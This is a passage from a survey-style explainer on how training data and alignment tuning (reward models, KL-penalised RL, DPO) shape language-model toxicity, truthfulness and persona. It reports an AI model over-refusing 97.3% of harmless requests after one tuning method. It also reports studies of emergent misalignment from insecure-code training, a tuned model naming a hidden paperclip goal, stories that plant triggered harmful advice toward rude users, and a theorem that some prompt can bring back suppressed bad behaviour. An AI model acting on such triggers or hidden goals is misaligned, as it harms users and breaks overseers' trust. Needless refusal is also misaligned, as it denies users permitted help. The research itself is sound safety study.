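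*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a rate of only 9.89% for its own ordinary base model on the same set of openings. The rates for the two ordinary base models differ fourfold, so neither can represent base models in general. Differences in training text, sampling or judging could all contribute to the gap.

Removing harmful text from the training data does not necessarily lower the rate of harmful continuations. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on four base models in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was less safe than the other three, which had also learned from rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. A model can apparently continue a dangerous opening without having learned from much text of that kind, perhaps because continuing a set of instructions is a very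 general skill.

All of these are small research models, and the largest in HAVOC has only 27 billion weights. A small model may comply with a dangerous request but get the instructions wrong, so a larger one that complied equally often could do more harm.

### The limits of automatic scorers

Most of the toxicity figures above depend on the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit designed to detect comments rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% to support their threshold, although the 80% is the relevant figure for model-written text.

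Taking the worst of 25 continuations magnifies the scorer's errors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations at random, 22% of openings would count as leading to toxic text even if the model had written nothing toxic. A false-alarm rate of 2.7% would produce GPT-3's 50% figure for non-toxic openings. Real errors probably cluster on particular openings, which would weaken the effect, but part of that 50% is probably false alarms.

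Jigsaw also changed the scorer over time without announcing every update. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic openings. Scores from 2020 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, and an apparent improvement between older and newer models could come from a change in the scorer.

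Other errors depend on the form of the text. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that scores seem to rise with sentence length, which would penalise models that write longer sentences. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the scorer scores only the first 501 characters and misses implied hatred. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun these tests with the original scorer.

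Some newer tests, including HAVOC and *TriEval* (2026), use a language model as the judge instead, so researchers can write their own definition of harm and include misinformation or the encouragement of self-harm. Of the pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled toxic by hand, GPT-4 Omni caught 79% and the Perspective API caught 51%. But Gemma 2 27B caught only 23% with the same instructions, which the researchers had refined for GPT-4 Omni. A company can also update a judge that it hosts, as Jigsaw did with its scorer. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that has both a fixed version for researchers to cite and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid.

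## Contradictory training text: which claim and which voice a model learns

If documents disagree and the earlier text doesn't indicate which claim will follow, a model minimises its loss by giving each claim a probability in proportion to how often it appears, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. On the web, true and false claims rarely appear in equal numbers or in identical contexts. A model could therefore favour the true claim, the popular one, or whichever fits the style of the text so far.

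### Popular misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat common false beliefs. They wrote 817 short questions that they expected some people to get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training text. By contrast, when GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 as the answer to 1,241 × 123, it had simply failed to learn multiplication. A model that predicted its training text better should make fewer such mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

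The results fitted this prediction. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only "You smash a mirror," while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The best result came from the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access who answered 250 of them. These scores count replies such as "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

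Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They tried their first drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. This selection lowers that model's score and could make it look worse than the smaller GPT-3 models. However, larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers had not used to select questions. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording that involved no misconception, so odd phrasing doesn't explain the gap either.

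The decline in truthfulness with model size did not last. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2022 follow-up by other researchers in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. Current models approach the human score on a revised version of the test, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). LLM Stats, a site that collects reported scores, lists 77.5% as the highest score among 17 models. That model was tuned, so its score is poor evidence of what pre-training alone teaches.

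High scores have also become harder to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. The test's makers responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which offers one true and one false answer per question. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, so the makers concluded that past results were probably valid.

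The new version has shortcuts too. Namjoo and colleagues gave a classifier six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, without showing it the question. It identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Other researchers trained a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83% accuracy, though some of its success may reflect real knowledge, because many false answers are false whatever the question.

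*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test has leaked into training data. Shortcuts and leaks mostly raise scores, so they make a good score today weak evidence of truthfulness, but they do not explain why the models of 2021 did badly.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

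TruthfulQA cannot show whether training itself favours truth, because web pages repeat or correct some misconceptions more often than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by generating the training text with a program. The text consisted of 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million weights from scratch on this text.

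In one version of the text, the errors were random. In the other, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, as if their author believed a false rule. Both versions had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov instead compared it with every incorrect solution that the program could have produced:

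share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that reproduced the proportions in the text would score exactly 50%, however many forms the error could take. The pairwise comparison lacks this property. Suppose the answer to a problem is 40, and the program could have produced the errors 38, 44, 46 and 50. The training text contains the problem once with 40 and once with 44. Three models might give these probabilities:

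| What the model has learned | 40 | 44 | Each other error | 40 against 44 only | 40 against all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solutions by heart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The possible errors, but not which one appears | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 80% | 50% |
| The same, with a preference for 40 | 0.59 | 0.1025 | 0.1025 | 85% | 59% |

The model in the second row gives half its probability to wrong answers, matching their share in the text. It still rates the correct answer as more likely than each wrong one, because it spreads that half over four errors. A good score on pairwise tests therefore looks like a preference for truth, but it may only reflect uncertainty about which error comes next.

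In the experiment, problems had an average of 12 possible errors. For the model with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against all of them and 77.6% against only the error in the text. The correct solution beat that error in 87.4% of pairs. A second set of problems, written by a different program, gave a share of 59.4%. The model does prefer the correct answer over random errors, but measured above a 50% baseline, that preference is about a third or a quarter as large as in the pairwise figures.

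The smaller models scored below 50%, but this does not show that they preferred errors, because small models also assign probability to wrong solutions that never occur in their training text. On a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model assigned only 64.1% of the probability to the correct solution, while the largest assigned it 99.7%.

The correct solution had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and roughly half of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Results were similar for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, at 49% to 51% against a consistent rule and 54% to 57% against random errors.

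When Krestnikov changed the proportions, models mostly followed the majority if the errors were consistent. With 60% of the text following the false rule, they favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 80%, in 90% of pairs. Random errors had much less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, models still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, whereas copying the proportions would give it 20%. Even if the four errors in the text received all the remaining probability, each would average only about 16%.

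Random errors split the model's probability among many different wrong answers, so a program that always picks the most likely token is more likely to give the user the right answer. The largest models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, against 35.5% for those trained on consistent errors. Splitting the probability this way makes the pairwise comparison exaggerate how much a model favours truth, but it also helps the model give right answers.

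Thousands of pages may repeat the same popular misconception, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while people who misremember a date are likely to give different wrong dates. If Krestnikov's results also hold for web text, training should correct careless mistakes much better than shared misconceptions. This would explain the pattern in TruthfulQA.

One experiment was an exception. Its false rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the remaining steps correct. Although the rule was consistent, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% with 86 million weights and 62.6% with 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which consistent errors training filters out.

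A further experiment made the random errors partly predictable by using the last digit of one number in the problem to determine which of ten amounts the program added to the answer. In a model with 474 million weights, the correct solution's share fell to 43.4%, from 54.9% with unpredictable errors. The correct solution was still more likely than the error the rule selected, and its share could have fallen because the model learned the arithmetic less well rather than because it moved towards the false rule.

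These problems are very different from web text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and withdrew three conclusions from an earlier version of the study after better measurements contradicted them. An experiment that changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs likewise found no preference for the original, but the random version of that test was uninterpretable because a paragraph can be wrong in too many ways to count. Unlike errors in isolated sums, false claims on the web also conflict with other text. For example, a page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia conflicts with pages about the parliament in Canberra. Such conflicts might give true claims an advantage that is missing from these experiments.

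### Who is speaking

Krestnikov deliberately gave right and wrong solutions the same format, but web pages differ in style, and a model can use those differences to reduce its loss. Suppose the thousand documents about Australia's capital are 500 reference pages, 480 of which name Canberra, and 500 casual posts, 220 of which name Canberra. The total is still 700, so a model that ignores style can do no better than an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.96 in reference pages and 0.44 in casual posts has an average loss of 0.43. Training therefore favors a model that infers what kind of writer produced the text so far.

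Joshi and colleagues propose that models separate truth from falsehood, without anyone labelling either, by learning personas, which are sets of stable traits that a model can imitate. Sources that tend to be accurate, such as the BBC and *The New York Times*, share features of style and belief, so a model can group them into a truthful persona. It can then infer from a question which persona is likely to answer.

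They tested this first on Alpaca, a tuned model. A simple classifier used the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model had produced any of it. The classifier did better than chance, but scored only about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers then trained Alpaca further on true answers to four-fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%, although the training questions gave no information about the test questions. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%.

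The improvement may partly come from the shortcuts that Namjoo and colleagues later measured, since a model that had only learned to answer "no" more often would also score better. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, a clear effect. There is therefore stronger evidence that a general habit of falsehood transfers between topics than that a habit of truthfulness does.

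A third experiment used artificial arithmetic in which each operation had a true and a false meaning, and each equation was labelled with its author. Some authors were accurate on every operation. Another author had been accurate on three operations and had never used a fourth. After training on the accurate authors' equations, a model gave high probability to the true answer for this other author, even on the fourth operation. When the accurate authors did not share a pattern of accuracy across operations, the model gave wrong answers for the same author. Accurate sources apparently have to resemble one another for a model to generalise from them.

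The researchers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever one it gave. This suggests that the model computes both and then selects the one that suits the author. If larger models work the same way, tuning for truthfulness would only need to change which answer the model selects, not teach it new facts. But the experiment labelled its authors, unlike real text, and its model had only four layers.

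### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic extend the idea from truthfulness to character in general, crediting the underlying idea to several earlier writers. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems from stories. Tuning then selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

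The researchers gave an untuned Claude model the start of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict such a passage well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. To predict a forum argument well, it also needs some representation of how the participants differ in temper and beliefs.

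If this account is right, tuning on an example reply should make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that reply. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code without telling the user also leads it to express a wish to harm people, since a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. Training on the same code doesn't have this broad effect when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also write it.

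Some behaviour of tuned models also resembles characters from the training text. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it very implausible that anything in tuning encouraged the model to give it. They also cite directions inside models that correspond to character traits.

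Other results fit less well with the idea that tuning changes only how a model portrays the Assistant. Researchers gave a tuned Claude model a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message ended before giving the result. The model continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variants of this test, the untuned version typically gave each outcome about 50%. The tuned model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so tuning had also changed how it wrote the user's side of the conversation.

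Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. It is also hard to say what behaviour would count against it, because it can explain many kinds of failure. For example, they attribute bizarre mistakes, such as denying and then affirming that 3 + 5 = 8, to the model portraying the Assistant badly.

### Traits absorbed from stories

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) presents a more direct challenge. It describes further training of the tuned model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. When later tested in ordinary conversations on other topics, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Training on harmless stories alone resulted in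 a rate of 0.9% with rude users.

The model also picked up the advisers' preferences. In another set of stories, only the advisers' body language suggested whether they liked working on spreadsheets, and their advice was equally helpful either way. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on these stories and then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time when the advisers had seemed to like such work, 16% when they had seemed to dislike it, and 43% after training on neutral stories.

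The model picked up traits more from some characters than others. When told not to do something, helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive characters talked about crows. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. The model also picked up more from advisers whose clothes or mugs had the name of an elite university than from those with the name of another university (49.6% against 21.7%).

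These results complicate the persona selection model because the stories are about other people and give no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. Pre-training is also unlikely to have produced a coherent character with a habit of mentioning bees for tuning to select. The researchers suggest that the model matches patterns in its internal state, so if a conversation with a user resembles a story closely enough, what followed in the story becomes likely in the conversation.

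The findings still support part of the persona account, since the similarity that matters is largely similarity of character. But they undermine the idea that tuning picks one character from a fixed set. A small amount of text can attach a new trait to a whole type of character, and the Assistant acquires the trait because it belongs to that type.

On the web, a polite, knowledgeable adviser who gives bad advice may therefore influence an assistant more than an openly abusive commenter does, yet a filter for insults will remove only the commenter's text. The strength of this effect in real pre-training is uncertain, because the researchers trained these models on concentrated sets of artificial stories. Simple triggered habits survived when they mixed in ordinary chat data, but an untuned model's preference for similar characters was much weaker when they diluted the stories with text like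 that used in pre-training.

### Errors from clean text

Contradictory sources are not the only cause of false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pre-trained model would make errors even if every document it was trained on were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had made a narrower version of this argument, limited to arbitrary facts.

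The proof compares generating text with judging it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

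err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_IIV is the share of the test that it gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid"). The term δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the texts it rates as valid and the probability that the training distribution gives them. It should be small after pre-training, because pre-training brings these probabilities together.

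For example, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model must name one of 365 dates. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. Half of the test items are valid, and the model gets all of those wrong, so err_IIV is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

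For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers derive a simpler rule. The error rate should be at least the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, an untuned model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from a standard method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

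The result does not apply to every model. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited true documents from its training text. But both would be poor at matching the distribution of language, which is the aim of pre-training. The proof also concerns models before tuning, and Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains errors, to produce higher error rates than their minimum.

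*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong because the training text repeats them so often. But the text also repeats misconceptions, so repetition does not protect against those. Contradictory text is therefore mainly a problem for well-known subjects, while a lack of text mainly affects obscure ones.

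The two problems also need different remedies. On a well-known subject, tuning can steer a model towards the more accurate of the voices it has learned. On an obscure subject, the model may have learned no accurate voice, and it then has to learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this answer because they score it the same as a wrong one.

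## How tuning changes the probability of each reply

Alignment tuning adjusts the weights set during pre-training, making some replies more likely and others less likely. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three standard techniques: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning and then use one or both of the others.

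### Learning from example replies

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict example replies to users' requests. The loss is the same as in pre-training, so the model again becomes more likely to produce text like its training data, but this time the developer chooses or writes that text.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company produced safety examples for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Reflection gave a model the company's written safety policy together with a request and sampled several replies. A judge model discarded replies that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the rest so that their reasoning no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained Beam on these replies without showing it the policy, so Beam had to learn the behaviour itself. Safety examples made up only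 1.6% of the examples in this part of the training.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a good reply common enough for later training to reward it. Beam at first rarely declined to answer factual questions, so Reflection trained it on a set in which about two-thirds of the example replies declined to answer. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This removes the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues criticise in most benchmarks.

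### Preference pairs and the reward model

It is often easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose an abusive reply has a reward of −2, an evasive one 0 and a helpful one 1. The formula then implies that people prefer the helpful reply to the evasive one 73% of the time and to the abusive one 95% of the time.

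Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to all three has no effect. The size of a difference reflects how often people prefer one reply to another, not how much better it is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, see this as a basic weakness of current reward models. If 95% of people prefer the helpful reply, the difference is 3 whether the abusive one would annoy its reader or terrify them. If everyone prefers the helpful reply, a larger difference always fits the data better, so the data put no upper limit on it.

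### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes the high-scoring replies more likely. One widely used procedure, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same request and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Maximising reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy would be to produce only the single text with the highest reward. This would be true even if the reward model were perfect. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. For one request, the quantity to maximise is

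J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible replies y, p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to a reply, and p(y) is its probability after tuning. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number β sets the price of departing from the starting model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible p in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a term λ(Σ p(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

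r(y) − β(log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward and then rescales. A proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that this is the only optimum: J equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between p and this distribution, so any other distribution scores lower.

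Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and the tuned model gives the updated probabilities. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, a text with a 10% chance of being inoffensive keeps a tenth of its original weight before rescaling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* notes that this equivalence was already known from work on control problems.

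### Three replies

Suppose a base model gives the three replies above probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the developer tunes it directly. (In practice, supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, so p₀ would already favor better replies.) With β = 1, the abusive reply's weight is 0.30 × e⁻² = 0.041, the evasive reply's is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, and the helpful reply's is 0.50 × e = 1.359. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.600, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

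| Reply | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | −2 | 30% | 2.5% | 0.14% |
| Evasive | 0 | 20% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Helpful | 1 | 50% | 85.0% | 94.7% |

At 0.14%, a million such requests would still produce about 1,400 abusive replies. Lowering β reduces this number very quickly. At β = 0.1, the abusive reply would appear about once in 18 trillion requests.

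The formula also shows that tuning multiplies the base model's odds between two replies by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Raters prefer the helpful reply to the abusive one by odds of about 20 to 1, and the base model's odds are 5 to 3. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the base model's odds by 20, which gives about 33 to 1. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 20 squared, or about 400.

It may seem odd that the best solution keeps any abuse at all. The scores at β = 1 explain why:

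| Model | Average reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Always gives the helpful reply | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Optimum with the abusive reply banned | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Optimum | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Banning the abusive reply raises the average reward by 0.07 but raises the divergence penalty by 0.10. When a reply's probability is close enough to zero, increasing it slightly lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the average reward, however low the reply's reward is, as long as it is finite.

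### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same aim but skips the separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as collapsing the usual sequence of stages into one supervised task. The method solves the reweighting formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

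Z is the same for all replies to a request, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that depends only on the probabilities of the two models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(p(B) / p₀(B)) − β log(p(A) / p₀(A))))

The developer can therefore adjust the language model itself until this formula fits the recorded choices. In the example with β = 1, log(p/p₀) is 0.53 for the helpful reply and −2.47 for the abusive one, a difference of 3, which equals the difference in reward.

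According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), each DPO update has one part that raises the probability of the preferred reply and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one. The loss depends only on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even if both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody compared. One remedy is online DPO, in which the model being tuned writes new pairs during training and a reward model ranks them. This requires the reward model that standard DPO avoids, but the comparisons then cover what the tuned model currently tends to write.

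### What recent models use

Published recipes from late 2026 combine these methods in different ways. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes experiments on an open model with DPO on fixed pairs, online DPO and combinations of the two. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) went through 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each. Its developers also alternated reinforcement learning with further supervised fine-tuning, and averaged the model's weights from before and after the supervised stage to balance what each stage had taught.

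Reflection trained two specialised versions of Beam, one for technical tasks and one for conduct. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO-style reinforcement learning. Reflection then trained a final model to match the token probabilities of the two specialists. This last stage used no reward, so the rewards used to train the specialists influenced the final model indirectly, through those probabilities.

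In Beam's training, models applying written rules did much of the judging that human raters would otherwise have done. Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 under the name "constitutional AI". Reflection ranks its principles in three tiers: first safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant, then accuracy and following instructions, and then defaults about style and helpfulness. For safety, a judge model classified each reply, and the training rewarded Beam for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones.

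Human judgement still set the standard for helpfulness. Reflection had five people compare each pair of replies, collected new comparisons every two weeks, and adjusted its reward model to match their judgements. The reward model was a language model that compared each of Beam's replies with a fixed reference reply on nine attributes, such as correctness and tone. Written principles reduce human labour, but people still have to write them and check that the judge model applies them as people would.

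### Why tuning is not a filter

At the optimum of the formula, any reply that was possible before tuning remains possible, because the factor exp(r/β) is positive for every finite reward. Tuning to this optimum therefore doesn't filter out abusive or other bad replies, although people often describe it that way. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result and counts it as an advantage, because keeping every reply possible prevents the model from collapsing onto a few outputs.

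Korbak and colleagues describe a target that acts as a true filter, giving forbidden texts a probability of zero and leaving the proportions among all other texts unchanged. In the example, it would give 0% to the abusive reply, 28.6% to the evasive one and 71.4% to the helpful one. The helpful reply would remain 2.5 times as likely as the evasive one, as in the base model. Tuning with β = 0.5 leaves the abusive reply some probability and also changes the proportions between the permitted replies, making the helpful one more than 18 times as likely as the evasive one.

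Sampling settings can also reduce probabilities to zero. In training, Reflection used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. If the three replies were single tokens, this rule would eliminate the abusive one at β = 0.5. But real replies contain many tokens, and the rule removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are harmful, so it does not reliably prevent harmful replies.

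An output classifier is a separate program that checks a finished reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't change the language model's probabilities, and it can block only the harm it recognises. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of the tuned model's 1,400 abusive replies per million in the example, 140 would get through, and the classifier would also block about 10,000 acceptable replies. Developers can use tuning and classifiers together. Without tuning, the same classifier would let through 30,000 abusive replies per million, because the base model produces far more of them.

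Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that even tuning combined with an external filter cannot eliminate harm if the filter has limited computing power. They tested a range of existing models with filters that checked candidate replies or chose among them. As the filters examined more candidates, the measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model. This is weak evidence about actual harm because the measure relied on keywords, so it could count a refusal that named the danger as harmful and a dangerous reply in innocent words as safe.

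### A theorem about what remains

A bad reply with a probability of one in 18 trillion may still matter, because that probability applies to a particular context, and earlier text can change it greatly, as the tests of base models showed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, there is always some text that can bring back a behaviour that tuning has made rare but not removed.

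They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the bad component before any conversation begins. Much as in the persona selection model, the conversation then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text, and the weights shift accordingly. The theorem has three assumptions:

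- The weight w is greater than zero, however small.
- The two components remain distinguishable. However much text has come from P₋, its next sentence still differs from what P₊ would produce by at least a fixed average amount, measured as a KL divergence.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible text. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average behaviour never scores above some negative number γ.

So for any margin ε, some text will bring the whole model's average behaviour score below γ + ε. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the text by the same amount whether w was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

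The mixture itself assumes very little, since any distribution can be split in two. The theory's results depend mostly on its other assumptions, and it is unclear how well those describe real models. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a model, so in their experiments on Llama 2 they used a copy trained to behave badly in place of P₋. The results were consistent with the theory. They also estimated that the components were about five times as distinguishable in the tuned model as in the base model, so they conjectured that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though they tested only two behaviours.

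The requirement that P₋ behave badly after *every* text is especially strong, and developers can try to train a model that has no such component. Reflection trained Beam on conversations with harmful content in earlier turns, teaching it to recover and refuse in the last one. If a model always recovered, none of its components would behave badly after every text. Training on a finite number of conversations cannot guarantee that a model will always recover, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

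The theorem also proves only that such a text exists, not that a user could find it or that it would fit within a service's length limit. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to systems that generate several replies and pick the best-behaved one, but not to a classifier that can block every reply. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on tuning alone, but it does not show that a whole product must fail.

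Other researchers have accepted the mixture picture and looked for better ways to strengthen the good component. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, trained models on just 66 statements about personality traits, such as choosing words with care, and on no examples of harmful requests. The average failure rate of a Llama 3 model across collections of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. However, the model refused 97.3% of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so much of the gain may come from general caution. Even a large fall in failures is compatible with the theorem, which applies as long as any weight remains on the bad component.

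### Where practice departs from the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. The reweighting formula holds only if developers avoid both errors.

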